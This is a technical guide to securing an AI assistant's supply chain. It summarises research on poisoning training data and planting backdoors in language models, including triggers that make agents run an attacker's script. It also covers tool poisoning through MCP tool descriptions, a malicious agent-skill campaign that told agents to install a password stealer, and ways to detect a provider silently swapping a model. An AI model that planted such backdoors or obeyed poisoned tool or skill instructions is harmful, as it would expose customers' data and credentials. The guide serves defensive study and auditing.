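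*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of some 400 million images, for $60. The researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. COYO-700M's publisher took nearly a year to collect its image addresses, so 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains the day the dataset came out. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

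To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. This changed only 0.00025% of the dataset, but 60% of the time the model misclassified the image they had targeted. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack in practice and found none.

### What publishers changed

After the researchers warned the publishers, six of the datasets began including SHA-256 digests of their images. The researchers also added an option to check the digests to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three datasets published after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, did not include digests.

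LAION's digests later also helped it remove links to illegal images. In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset, LAION (2024) explains that it had computed digests of the original images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. When the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material in the original dataset that December, child-protection organisations supplied digests of known illegal images. By comparing the lists, LAION could remove 2,236 links, many of them probably already dead, without anyone having to open them.

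In the same case, a digest check would have passed any illegal image that was still online and unchanged, because LAION had computed its digests from a dataset that contained the links to those images.

Some of LAION's digests use MD5, an older method. *Trainwreck* recommends SHA-256 instead because attackers may be able to alter a file until its MD5 digest matches another file's. The practical attacks on MD5 require the attacker to create both files, so someone who bought an expired domain would struggle to match the digest of a stranger's photo. But a person who supplied the original photo could have prepared a harmful file with the same digest in advance.

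### When honest pages change

Strict digest checks discard a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, with a 2023 download from the same addresses. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same digest. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, even though websites routinely resize, crop or compress pictures for harmless reasons.

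A perceptual hash is less sensitive, and stays the same or nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to produce the expected hash, so perceptual hashing offers little protection against deliberate tampering.

Some downloaders check only that they received a usable file. *Theia* (2026) describes one that collected 100,000 images from a list of links to disaster photos. It guards against partial downloads and error pages returned as images, and replaces each failed link with another from the list. This produces the right number of intact images, but some may not be the ones the list's publisher saw. Two teams that run such a downloader a year apart may also train on different data.

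For the appliance photos, the team should start with the strict check. If too few images pass, it can review a sample of the changed ones, beginning with domains that have changed owners since the list came out. It should then store its own copies of the accepted images, if their licences allow it, so that later builds no longer depend on thousands of websites.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

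Digests can't reveal poisoned data that was present from the start, so it matters how much of this data an attacker needs. In earlier experiments, researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish whenever the trigger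 appeared in its input.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, though 100 was too few. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

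The researchers got a similar result when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. In the experiments that trained models from scratch, though, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and does limited harm. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

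### Backdoors that run commands

The more harmful behaviour tested so far needed much more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script. Only the initial training data was poisoned, so the backdoor had to survive three further rounds of training on clean data.

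With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked. With 2,500, the largest model produced the malicious command for 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents, the rate averaged 10.5% if the trigger was a string of rare symbols and was 92.7% if it was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. So 250 documents is not a general threshold.

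An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so through website comments. They inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters that developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters:

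0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million pages.

The assistant's team can't inspect the data that Example Lab used for the base model, so it has to rely on testing the finished weights and limiting what the model can do. It can inspect the support conversations. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* never installed its credential-stealing backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and usually needed about 1,000. Adding clean conversations wouldn't have protected the model from a fixed number of poisoned ones. A different backdoor might need fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so the team shouldn't treat 750 as a safe limit.

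### Schema and distribution checks

A schema check confirms that the data has the expected structure. For the support conversations, the build could require every record to contain a customer's message, a reply, a date and a language code, and stop if any of these is missing. The documentation for filoma, an open-source tool, describes similar checks for image datasets, which look for empty files, inconsistent dimensions, unbalanced labels and images that appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap makes a model look better than it is, because the test includes images it was trained on.

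A distribution check compares a new version of the data with the previous one. Suppose both versions have 20,000 conversations, but the number mentioning one repair firm has risen from 40 to 1,000. The firm may have signed a large contract, or someone may be trying to make the assistant recommend it. The build should stop until a person has read some of the new conversations.

This check only catches changes in things the team thought to count. The poisoned documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues presented the malicious rule as fact in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note. A file path in such a note wouldn't look strange, and counting a dataset's usual features probably wouldn't reveal it.

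### Duplicate and outlier filters

Developers of language models already filter their training data heavily, mostly to improve quality. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports removing exact copies by comparing digests and near-copies by comparing meaning, which together eliminated 11.6% of the tokens. It also reports dropping text that didn't appear to be English and documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search for similar documents that uses little compute, followed by a closer comparison based on the number of edits needed to turn one document into another.

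These filters would remove most of an attack that repeated the same text thousands of times, but they are less useful against an attacker who varies the wording. Graf and colleagues found that a filter for duplicate documents did not change how many poisoned pages survived, and Hu and colleagues spread their poison across thousands of topics and dozens of writing styles.

Outlier filters flag examples that are unlike the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones, setting them to flag the most unusual 2%. It also asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because they looked like ordinary, relevant training data.

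If a filter flags about 100 examples and none are poisoned, deleting them removes about 100 legitimate examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that such losses can affect some sources more than others and change the makeup of the dataset. In the support conversations, the filter might remove those about rare faults or those from customers who write in an unusual dialect. The team should have someone read the flagged conversations before deleting any, which is manageable for a dataset of this size.

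### When clean data makes poison stronger

Even a test that trains a model on the suspicious data alone can give the wrong result. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned other names.

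Their explanation is that nothing in the poisoned lists alone leads the model to connect the hidden trait with the name, because every example has the same name and task. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so the name stands out by contrast.

The effect also occurs with harmful behavior. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests when given a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. If the assistant's team mixes the public conversations with its own, it should therefore test an adapter trained on the full mixture, even if each dataset passed its checks separately.

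### Records for the document index

The manuals affect the assistant's answers without any training. If someone changes the repair phone number in a manual to their own, the assistant may start giving it to customers after the next refresh. A manual could also contain hidden instructions for the model. A tampered manual is easier to fix than a poisoned adapter because the team can delete the manual from the index without retraining.

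For each manual, the team should record its source, its digest, when they fetched it and who approved it. At each refresh, they can accept manuals with unchanged digests without further review. If a digest has changed, someone should compare the old and new text, paying particular attention to phone numbers, links and safety instructions. The team shouldn't automatically reject a changed manual, because the purpose of refreshing is to pick up the manufacturers' corrections.

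The team also needs two access records. The first shows which account added, changed or deleted each document. The assistant only needs permission to read the index, so any change made from its account is a warning sign. The second shows which passages the assistant retrieved for each answer. If the team discovers that a manual was wrong for two days in June, it can find the customers who received advice based on the wrong version. The second record contains customers' questions, so the team should restrict access to it and delete its entries after a set period.

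Predictable refresh timing can help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues showed this with Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots often end up in training data. The snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise a page just before it is copied. The snapshot keeps the vandalised version even if an editor fixes the page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, assuming no other obstacles, such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

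They suggested holding a snapshot before release and applying any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would increase the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. If the assistant's index included a public repair wiki, the team could do the same by fetching its pages one day and adding them the next, without any edits the wiki's moderators had reversed.

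### Origins and licences

A team's intended use of a dataset can be illegal even if the data has not been poisoned. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They found that on popular hosting sites, the licence was missing in over 70% of cases, and licence error rates were above 50%.

A correct licence label may not be enough either. The MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD licences all allow commercial use, but anyone who redistributes material under them has to include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 27.59% kept the notice.

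The paper argues that without these documents, ordinary copyright may apply instead of the permission. That is the worst case, though a publisher who chose a permissive label seems unlikely to sue over a missing file. A greater danger is that the publisher never had the right to offer the data on those terms. Earlier audits found that hosting sites had listed some datasets under more permissive terms than the datasets' creators intended.

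The team should trace the support conversations back to whoever collected them and compare the original terms with the label on the download page. It should also ask whether the customers in those conversations agreed to this use, since a copyright licence doesn't settle privacy questions. If the terms allow the use, the team can save a dated copy with the dataset and include it in the manifest, so that a later change to the terms stops the build. If the original terms forbid commercial use, the team needs the owner's permission or a different dataset, even if the label allows it.

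## Checking hosted models, tool servers and agent skills

The support conversations and the manuals are files, so the team can compute their digests and keep copies. It can't do this for the hosted fallback model or the repair firm's tool server, which their suppliers can change at any time after a build. Agent skills, which are packaged instructions for AI agents, are also files, but an agent following them can download something else long after the build. The team therefore has to keep checking these dependencies after deployment.

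### Dated versions and moving names

Each request to the fallback model includes the name of the model the team wants. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes moving names such as gpt-4o, which the provider can point to a newer model, from dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. It recommends using a dated version and recording it with each run. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced one moving name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

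They also compared nine model providers, all of which offer versioned names. Only two publish a list showing which version each moving name currently points to. The model name in a response is the provider's own statement, and none of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one the provider tested and described.

Even a dated model version may change its behaviour over time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again exactly a year later. Each time, the model made 5,400 decisions about investing in the same startup, with founders who differed only in name and university. Its overall pattern of preferences had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

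This is evidence of a change in the overall pattern only, since no single preference changed significantly under the strictest test. The 2025 responses also didn't include the name of the model that produced them. OpenAI states in its documentation that infrastructure updates, made a few times a year, can alter the same model's output, but Facchini couldn't establish the cause here.

Providers sometimes redirect a versioned name too. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in its changelog, but according to Facchini, the model's responses did not indicate it. The team should therefore follow the provider's changelog as well as log any model name in the responses.

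### Retirement dates

A dated version eventually stops working. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated (still working, but with an announced end date) or shut down. Facchini compared the notice providers promise for ordinary models with the notice they actually gave.

| Provider | Minimum notice promised | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
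| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1 was still active in October 2026 |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI, which hosts other developers' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason in this case.

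Moving names can be shut down too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for chatgpt-image-latest. Shutdown notices can also be confusing. *Clarification needed*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, asks whether the shutdown of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on 10 December also affects the name gpt-5-mini.

The team can check for retirement at build time by recording the shutdown date in its inventory and stopping any build within 60 days of it. A scheduled job should run the same check, in case nobody builds the assistant for months.

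### Routers and resellers

The team might buy access to the fallback model through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosting companies. The hosts may run the same model differently, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision to save money. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model. The team should choose one host in the router's settings and turn off automatic substitution.

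Resellers that hide where their models come from are much riskier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested three of the services in detail. Eleven of 24 endpoints (addresses for reaching a particular model) failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

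A failed fingerprint test doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, and these results don't apply to routers that disclose their hosts. But a company with access to the official service has little reason to risk using a reseller.

### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers have developed cheap tests that need only the provider's ordinary interface. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some providers return on request. The test repeatedly sends the letter "x", asks for one token and averages each candidate token's log probability across the requests. A large shift in these averages between batches of requests suggests that something has changed.

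The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of these. On models that the researchers had deliberately altered, the test gave the altered model a higher score than the original 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Asking 100 algebra questions instead would cost $332, and that method was slightly less accurate, at 87.8%. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the router OpenRouter returned the probabilities the test needs.

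Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. Their method uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the model can break the tie:

1. Set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that produce different answers.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
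3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

This method scored 90% on deliberately altered models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 61% at the same cost. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. About 22% of the endpoints in a larger search had no suitable prompts.

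A dishonest host could evade these tests by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, after adjusting for differences in temperature and similar settings. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, a host that substituted another model for 10% of requests. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the change, even with 400 requests.

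*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test that compares each answer with answers from a local copy of the model. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, an adapted version of this test detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. Both tests require the advertised model's weights, so the team could use them on a hosted open-weight model but not on a proprietary one.

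### An acceptance test for the fallback model

A change detector can't show whether the new behaviour is worse for customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends writing down what the model must do, such as always returning valid JSON, and testing the model against those rules. The team could prepare questions with checkable answers, such as what an error code means or which details a booking needs.

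The number of questions depends on the size of the drop the team wants to notice. If the model normally passes a share p₀ of them and the share falls to p₁, the team needs approximately

n ≈ [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)².

The two constants come from the normal distribution. They give a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing a real drop. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives

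n ≈ (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 101.

Smaller drops need many more questions.

| Pass rate falls from 90% to | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 30 |
| 80% | About 100 |
| 85% | About 360 |
| 88% | About 2,070 |

Suppose the team uses 100 questions and raises an alarm if the model passes fewer than 85. The chance of a false alarm is then 4%. The team has an 87% chance of noticing a fall in the pass rate to 80%, but only a 43% chance of noticing a fall to 85%.

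If the team ran this test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would be 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71%. The team should repeat a failed test before switching models, because two false alarms in a row would happen only 0.16% of the time.

These figures assume that the normal pass rate is stable. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) sent the same questions to Gemini 3 Flash on four dates, about two weeks apart. At the low reasoning setting, accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. The team should run its own test on several days over a few weeks before choosing a threshold, or it may mistake ordinary variation for a new model.

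An average can also hide a rare but dangerous mistake, such as telling a customer to open a microwave's casing. If the model makes that mistake in 1% of relevant answers, a test of 100 relevant questions would miss it 37% of the time. The team would need 299 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team should test dangerous topics separately and treat a single confirmed failure as a reason to stop using the model for them.

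### What a tool server sends

The repair firm's tool server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools. When the assistant connects, the server sends a definition of each tool, which might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | book_repair |
| Description | Books a technician's visit. Use after the customer agrees to a date. |
| Parameters | Address, appliance, date, notes |

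The assistant's software adds this text to the model's input to explain when and how to use the tool. The model can't reliably separate facts about a tool from instructions, so the description can influence it much as the team's own prompt does. Someone who took over the server could add an instruction to copy the customer's whole conversation into the notes. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

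The team can guard against such a change by approving the definitions in advance:

1. Download the definitions and put them in a fixed order and format, as with a dataset's manifest.
2. Have a person read them, then store the approved text and its digest in the team's code repository.
3. Recompute the digest whenever the server sends its definitions, and block any tool whose definition has changed.

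The digest doesn't cover the server's code, so the repair firm could start selling customers' addresses without changing the definition. It also doesn't cover the tool's replies, which the model reads and which could contain malicious instructions. If the team ran the tool server itself from a downloaded package, it could pin the package's digest too, but it can't do this for a server that the repair firm runs.

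### Surveys of tool servers

In August 2026, the public MCP registry listed 21,643 servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. In 40.6% of cases, the server's description or destination had changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, and many were probably harmless.

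More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol doesn't notify existing users when this happens. Kraishan believes that most were routine migrations, but a user can't distinguish a migration from a takeover. The team should therefore store the approved host as well as the definitions, and treat a new host as a new supplier. The registry doesn't record old definitions, so the team can't look them up there.

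Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand. Of these, 129 (44%) were false alarms, but the rate varied widely by type of problem.

| Problem reported | Share of findings that were false |
|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 7% |
| User's access token passed on to another service | 21% |
| Network access without authentication | 29% |
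| Outsider's input can run commands | 83% |

A team could reasonably stop a build for the first problem in the table, but someone should confirm the last one before blocking a server. The scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions, although it would miss disguised ones. An earlier study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), found only four false alarms among 41 flagged servers, as well as six suspicious tool descriptions in one registry. The two studies used different scanners and different rules for judging findings, so their false-alarm rates aren't directly comparable.

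The team can't see the repair firm's source code, so it can scan only the definitions. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that a Cisco scanner that works from descriptions flagged tools merely because they had powerful legitimate functions. The scanner also missed real flaws in the code behind harmless descriptions.

Testing a live server can reveal some of those flaws, if its owner agrees. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Between two rounds of measurement, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

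### Skills that turned malicious

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. The assistant doesn't use any, but its programmers may use them with coding agents. According to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, one registry, skills.sh, lists more than a million skills.

In August 2026 Zenity Labs reported in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* that an attacker had copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a look-alike GitHub account. The copied skills were still harmless when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

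By 2 August the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. One person could install several skills, or the same one several times, so the installs aren't a count of victims. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of the report.

A team that had reviewed the skills on 5 July and pinned them to that commit would have kept the harmless instructions. The attacker put malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July and changed the skills five days later. A reviewer who read only the main files after that change could easily have missed the attack, because the malicious command was in a secondary guide that agents opened only when they needed to install Paperclip. The review and the digest should cover the entire folder and anything else an agent would install by following its instructions.

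The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, and researchers caught both within two hours. The malicious skills stayed online for three weeks, so the three-day cooldown that works well for popular packages would have given little protection against them.

### Scanning skills

It is unclear how common malicious skills are. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate that about 17% of skills analysed in the first weeks of OpenClaw, an AI agent platform, were malicious. The studies covered different skills and used different methods, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for skills.sh today.

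Scanners' detection rates also vary widely depending on the attacks in the test. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Snyk's scanner wrongly flagged 82 of the harmless ones (2%) and found 28.7% of the malicious ones. VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, wrongly flagged only four but found 21.6%. On the 703 malicious skills that came from real attacks, VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 87.9%. But 81% of those skills came from two accounts, so the higher rate may mostly reflect how well it recognises a few campaigns.

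At Snyk's error rates, if 0.16% of skills were malicious, about 98% of alarms would be false.

Written instructions are particularly hard to scan. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found that scanning a skill's files without running them often revealed malicious code but showed little or no sign of attacks written in ordinary language. Running a skill in isolation can reveal what those instructions make an agent do. In an announcement for its own scanning service, Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens more malicious skills this way. An attack that waits for a particular date or task could still go undetected.

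### Narrow permissions

A skill that isn't malicious can also cause damage if the agent using it has too much access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills could be made to perform a malicious action under at least one configuration. Unit 42 warns that a skill can use all the authority of the agent that loads it. Programmers should therefore run coding agents on machines without production passwords and allow network connections only to approved addresses.

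The assistant needs limits on its tools too. Its account with the repair firm should be able to create bookings but not read other customers' records. Rejecting bookings that contain unnecessary information helps protect against both a backdoored model and a poisoned tool description. Ordinary code can do this by checking that the address belongs to the customer, the date is valid and the notes contain only a short description of the fault. These checks can't control what the repair firm does with an address it needs.

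### A replacement that works

Sometimes the only safe response to a change is to stop using the supplier. Models can also become unavailable, as Anthropic's Fable models were from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to Facchini's record of provider practices. The team therefore needs a fallback model that it has already tested, with an account, access keys and settings in place. It should regularly run the acceptance test on both the current model and the fallback, and practise switching between them.

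The provider's suggested successor may not behave like the old model. In all four pairs that Facchini compared, the successor had a different pattern of preferences. Another host may offer the old model for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon planned to keep it on its cloud for another 143 days. Switching hosts gives a team time to find a permanent replacement, but the team should retest the model there because hosts can add their own content filters.

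A replacement model is less useful if it depends on the same company as the original. In the dependency graph, the shared dependencies of two models a and b are R(a) ∩ R(b), the nodes reachable from both. The team should add the cloud companies to the graph before comparing the models. It should also check the software on the route to each model, because a compromised gateway library could affect both.

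Suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both run on a cloud that is down 0.5% of the time, both are unavailable for at least about 44 hours a year. A second model on that cloud would still help if the provider withdrew the first, but to keep the assistant running through a cloud outage, the team would need to run the second model on a different cloud or on its own machine.

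## Carrying out a dependency audit

The checks so far look at one dependency at a time, when it enters the system or when it changes. An audit looks at the whole assistant on one day and compares the inventory with what the system really uses. The team can do it in eight steps:

1. Set the scope.
2. Collect the recorded inventory.
3. Discover independently what is in use.
4. Reconcile the two lists.
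5. Rank the risks.
6. Assign the repairs.
7. Test the response to an incident.
8. Set the date or event that will trigger the next audit.

### Scope and discovery

The team should audit the container image customers are using now, identified by its digest, because the latest code in the repository may be weeks ahead of it. The scope should also include the build pipeline, the training of the adapter and the coding agents on programmers' laptops, because a compromised dependency in any of these could harm customers. The team can't inspect the fallback provider's servers, so it should list them as excluded. Otherwise a reader may assume somebody checked them.

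Next, the team saves a copy of the inventory for that release before checking it for mistakes. Without that copy, the team couldn't tell how inaccurate the original record was if someone corrected entries during the audit.

Discovery uses the same methods as drawing the dependency graph, such as scanning the image and logging the files that the running system opens. It shouldn't start from the inventory, because it would then mostly find what the inventory already lists. For the same reason, agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share an input. Zhou and colleagues gave two vulnerability scanners equally accurate package lists for 16 projects. The scanners agreed almost perfectly, but 104 of their 113 alerts were false.

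### Coverage and accuracy

Two fractions summarise how well the lists match:

coverage = (recorded and found) ÷ found

accuracy = (recorded and found) ÷ recorded

Low coverage means the system uses dependencies that are missing from the inventory. Low accuracy means the inventory lists dependencies that discovery didn't find. An entry should count as a match only if the version is right, so one wrong version lowers both figures. The team should calculate both figures separately for each kind of dependency, because packages far outnumber services and a combined figure will hide gaps among the services. The assistant's results might look like this.

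| Kind | Recorded | Found | Both | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 65 | 70 | 56 | 80% | 86% |
| Models and datasets | 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Hosted services | 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Build tools | 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 100% |

Neither fraction measures importance. An unrecorded build tool that can read the company's passwords matters more than ten unrecorded packages that never run.

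### Estimating what both methods missed

Coverage also overstates how complete the inventory is if discovery missed something. A team that used two discovery methods can estimate how much both missed. Suppose the image scan found 60 packages, the log of opened files found 50, and 40 were in both lists. Together the methods found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 packages.

The scan found 40 of the 50 packages in the log, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all packages, then its 60 are 80% of the total, which must be 75. In general, if the methods find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common, the estimated total is

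N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75.

About five packages are probably still unseen. The total could be anywhere from 70 to about 81 through chance alone. If the total is 75, the inventory covers between 56 and 61 packages, depending on how many of the five unseen ones it lists.

The formula assumes that the methods miss dependencies independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, their results overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low. For example, if someone had also copied 15 libraries into the image by hand and neither method could recognise them, the real total would be 90, but the counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, and the formula would still give 75.

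The error can be much larger than that. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) compared two maps of which functions can run in asciinema, a small Python program. The first, produced by an analysis tool called Joern, contained 11 functions. The second, drawn by hand by other researchers, contained 68, including all 11. The formula gives 11 × 68 ÷ 11 = 68, which suggests that nothing is missing, but 124 functions executed when the program was run.

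The estimate can also be too high if the methods find different kinds of dependency. A lockfile lists packages and a network log shows hosted services, so their results barely overlap and the formula gives a total that is far too large. The team should choose two methods that detect the same kind of dependency but work differently, and treat the result as a rough minimum.

### Ranking the risks

An audit usually produces more findings than a team can fix in a week. Five questions help to decide which to fix first. Here are the answers for two invented flaws, one in the assistant's HTTP library and the other in a PDF reader that converts the manuals for the document index.

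| Question | HTTP library | PDF reader |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the flaw, from 0 to 10? | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Are attackers exploiting it? | Yes | No sign of it |
| Can the flawed code run? | Yes, on every call to a model provider | Yes, if a manufacturer's manual contains a malicious form |
| Which secrets can the component reach? | The model providers' keys | None |
| How many systems are in its affected set? | One, the assistant | Two, the assistant and the staff search tool |

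The HTTP flaw should be fixed first, even though the PDF reader's flaw has a higher severity score. The score measures how bad a flaw could be in general, but attackers are already using the HTTP flaw, and it could give them keys they could use to cost the company money within minutes. The PDF reader runs in a separate job with no secrets or network access, so its fix can wait a few days even though the flaw affects more systems.

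CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which PortSwigger's *SBOM turns on flashing lights on the dashboard* dates to autumn 2021, lists flaws that attackers have used. EPSS, a separate system, predicts how likely a flaw is to be exploited. A flaw in the catalogue should be given higher priority at once, while a low EPSS prediction is a weaker reason to lower a flaw's priority.

Whether the code can run matters only when ranking accidental flaws. A malicious release may run as soon as someone installs it or starts Python, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 did, so it goes to the top of the list regardless of which functions the assistant calls.

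### How much reachability analysis helps

To find out whether flawed code can run, a tool builds a call graph, in which each arrow shows one function calling another. It follows the arrows from the functions where the program begins, and if it never reaches the flawed function, it reports that function as unreachable. SBOM tools can't do this because they record which packages are present, not which functions call each other. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) used Log4j as a test case for three SBOM tools. All three correctly matched the vulnerable package, but their output gave no evidence about whether the dangerous function could run.

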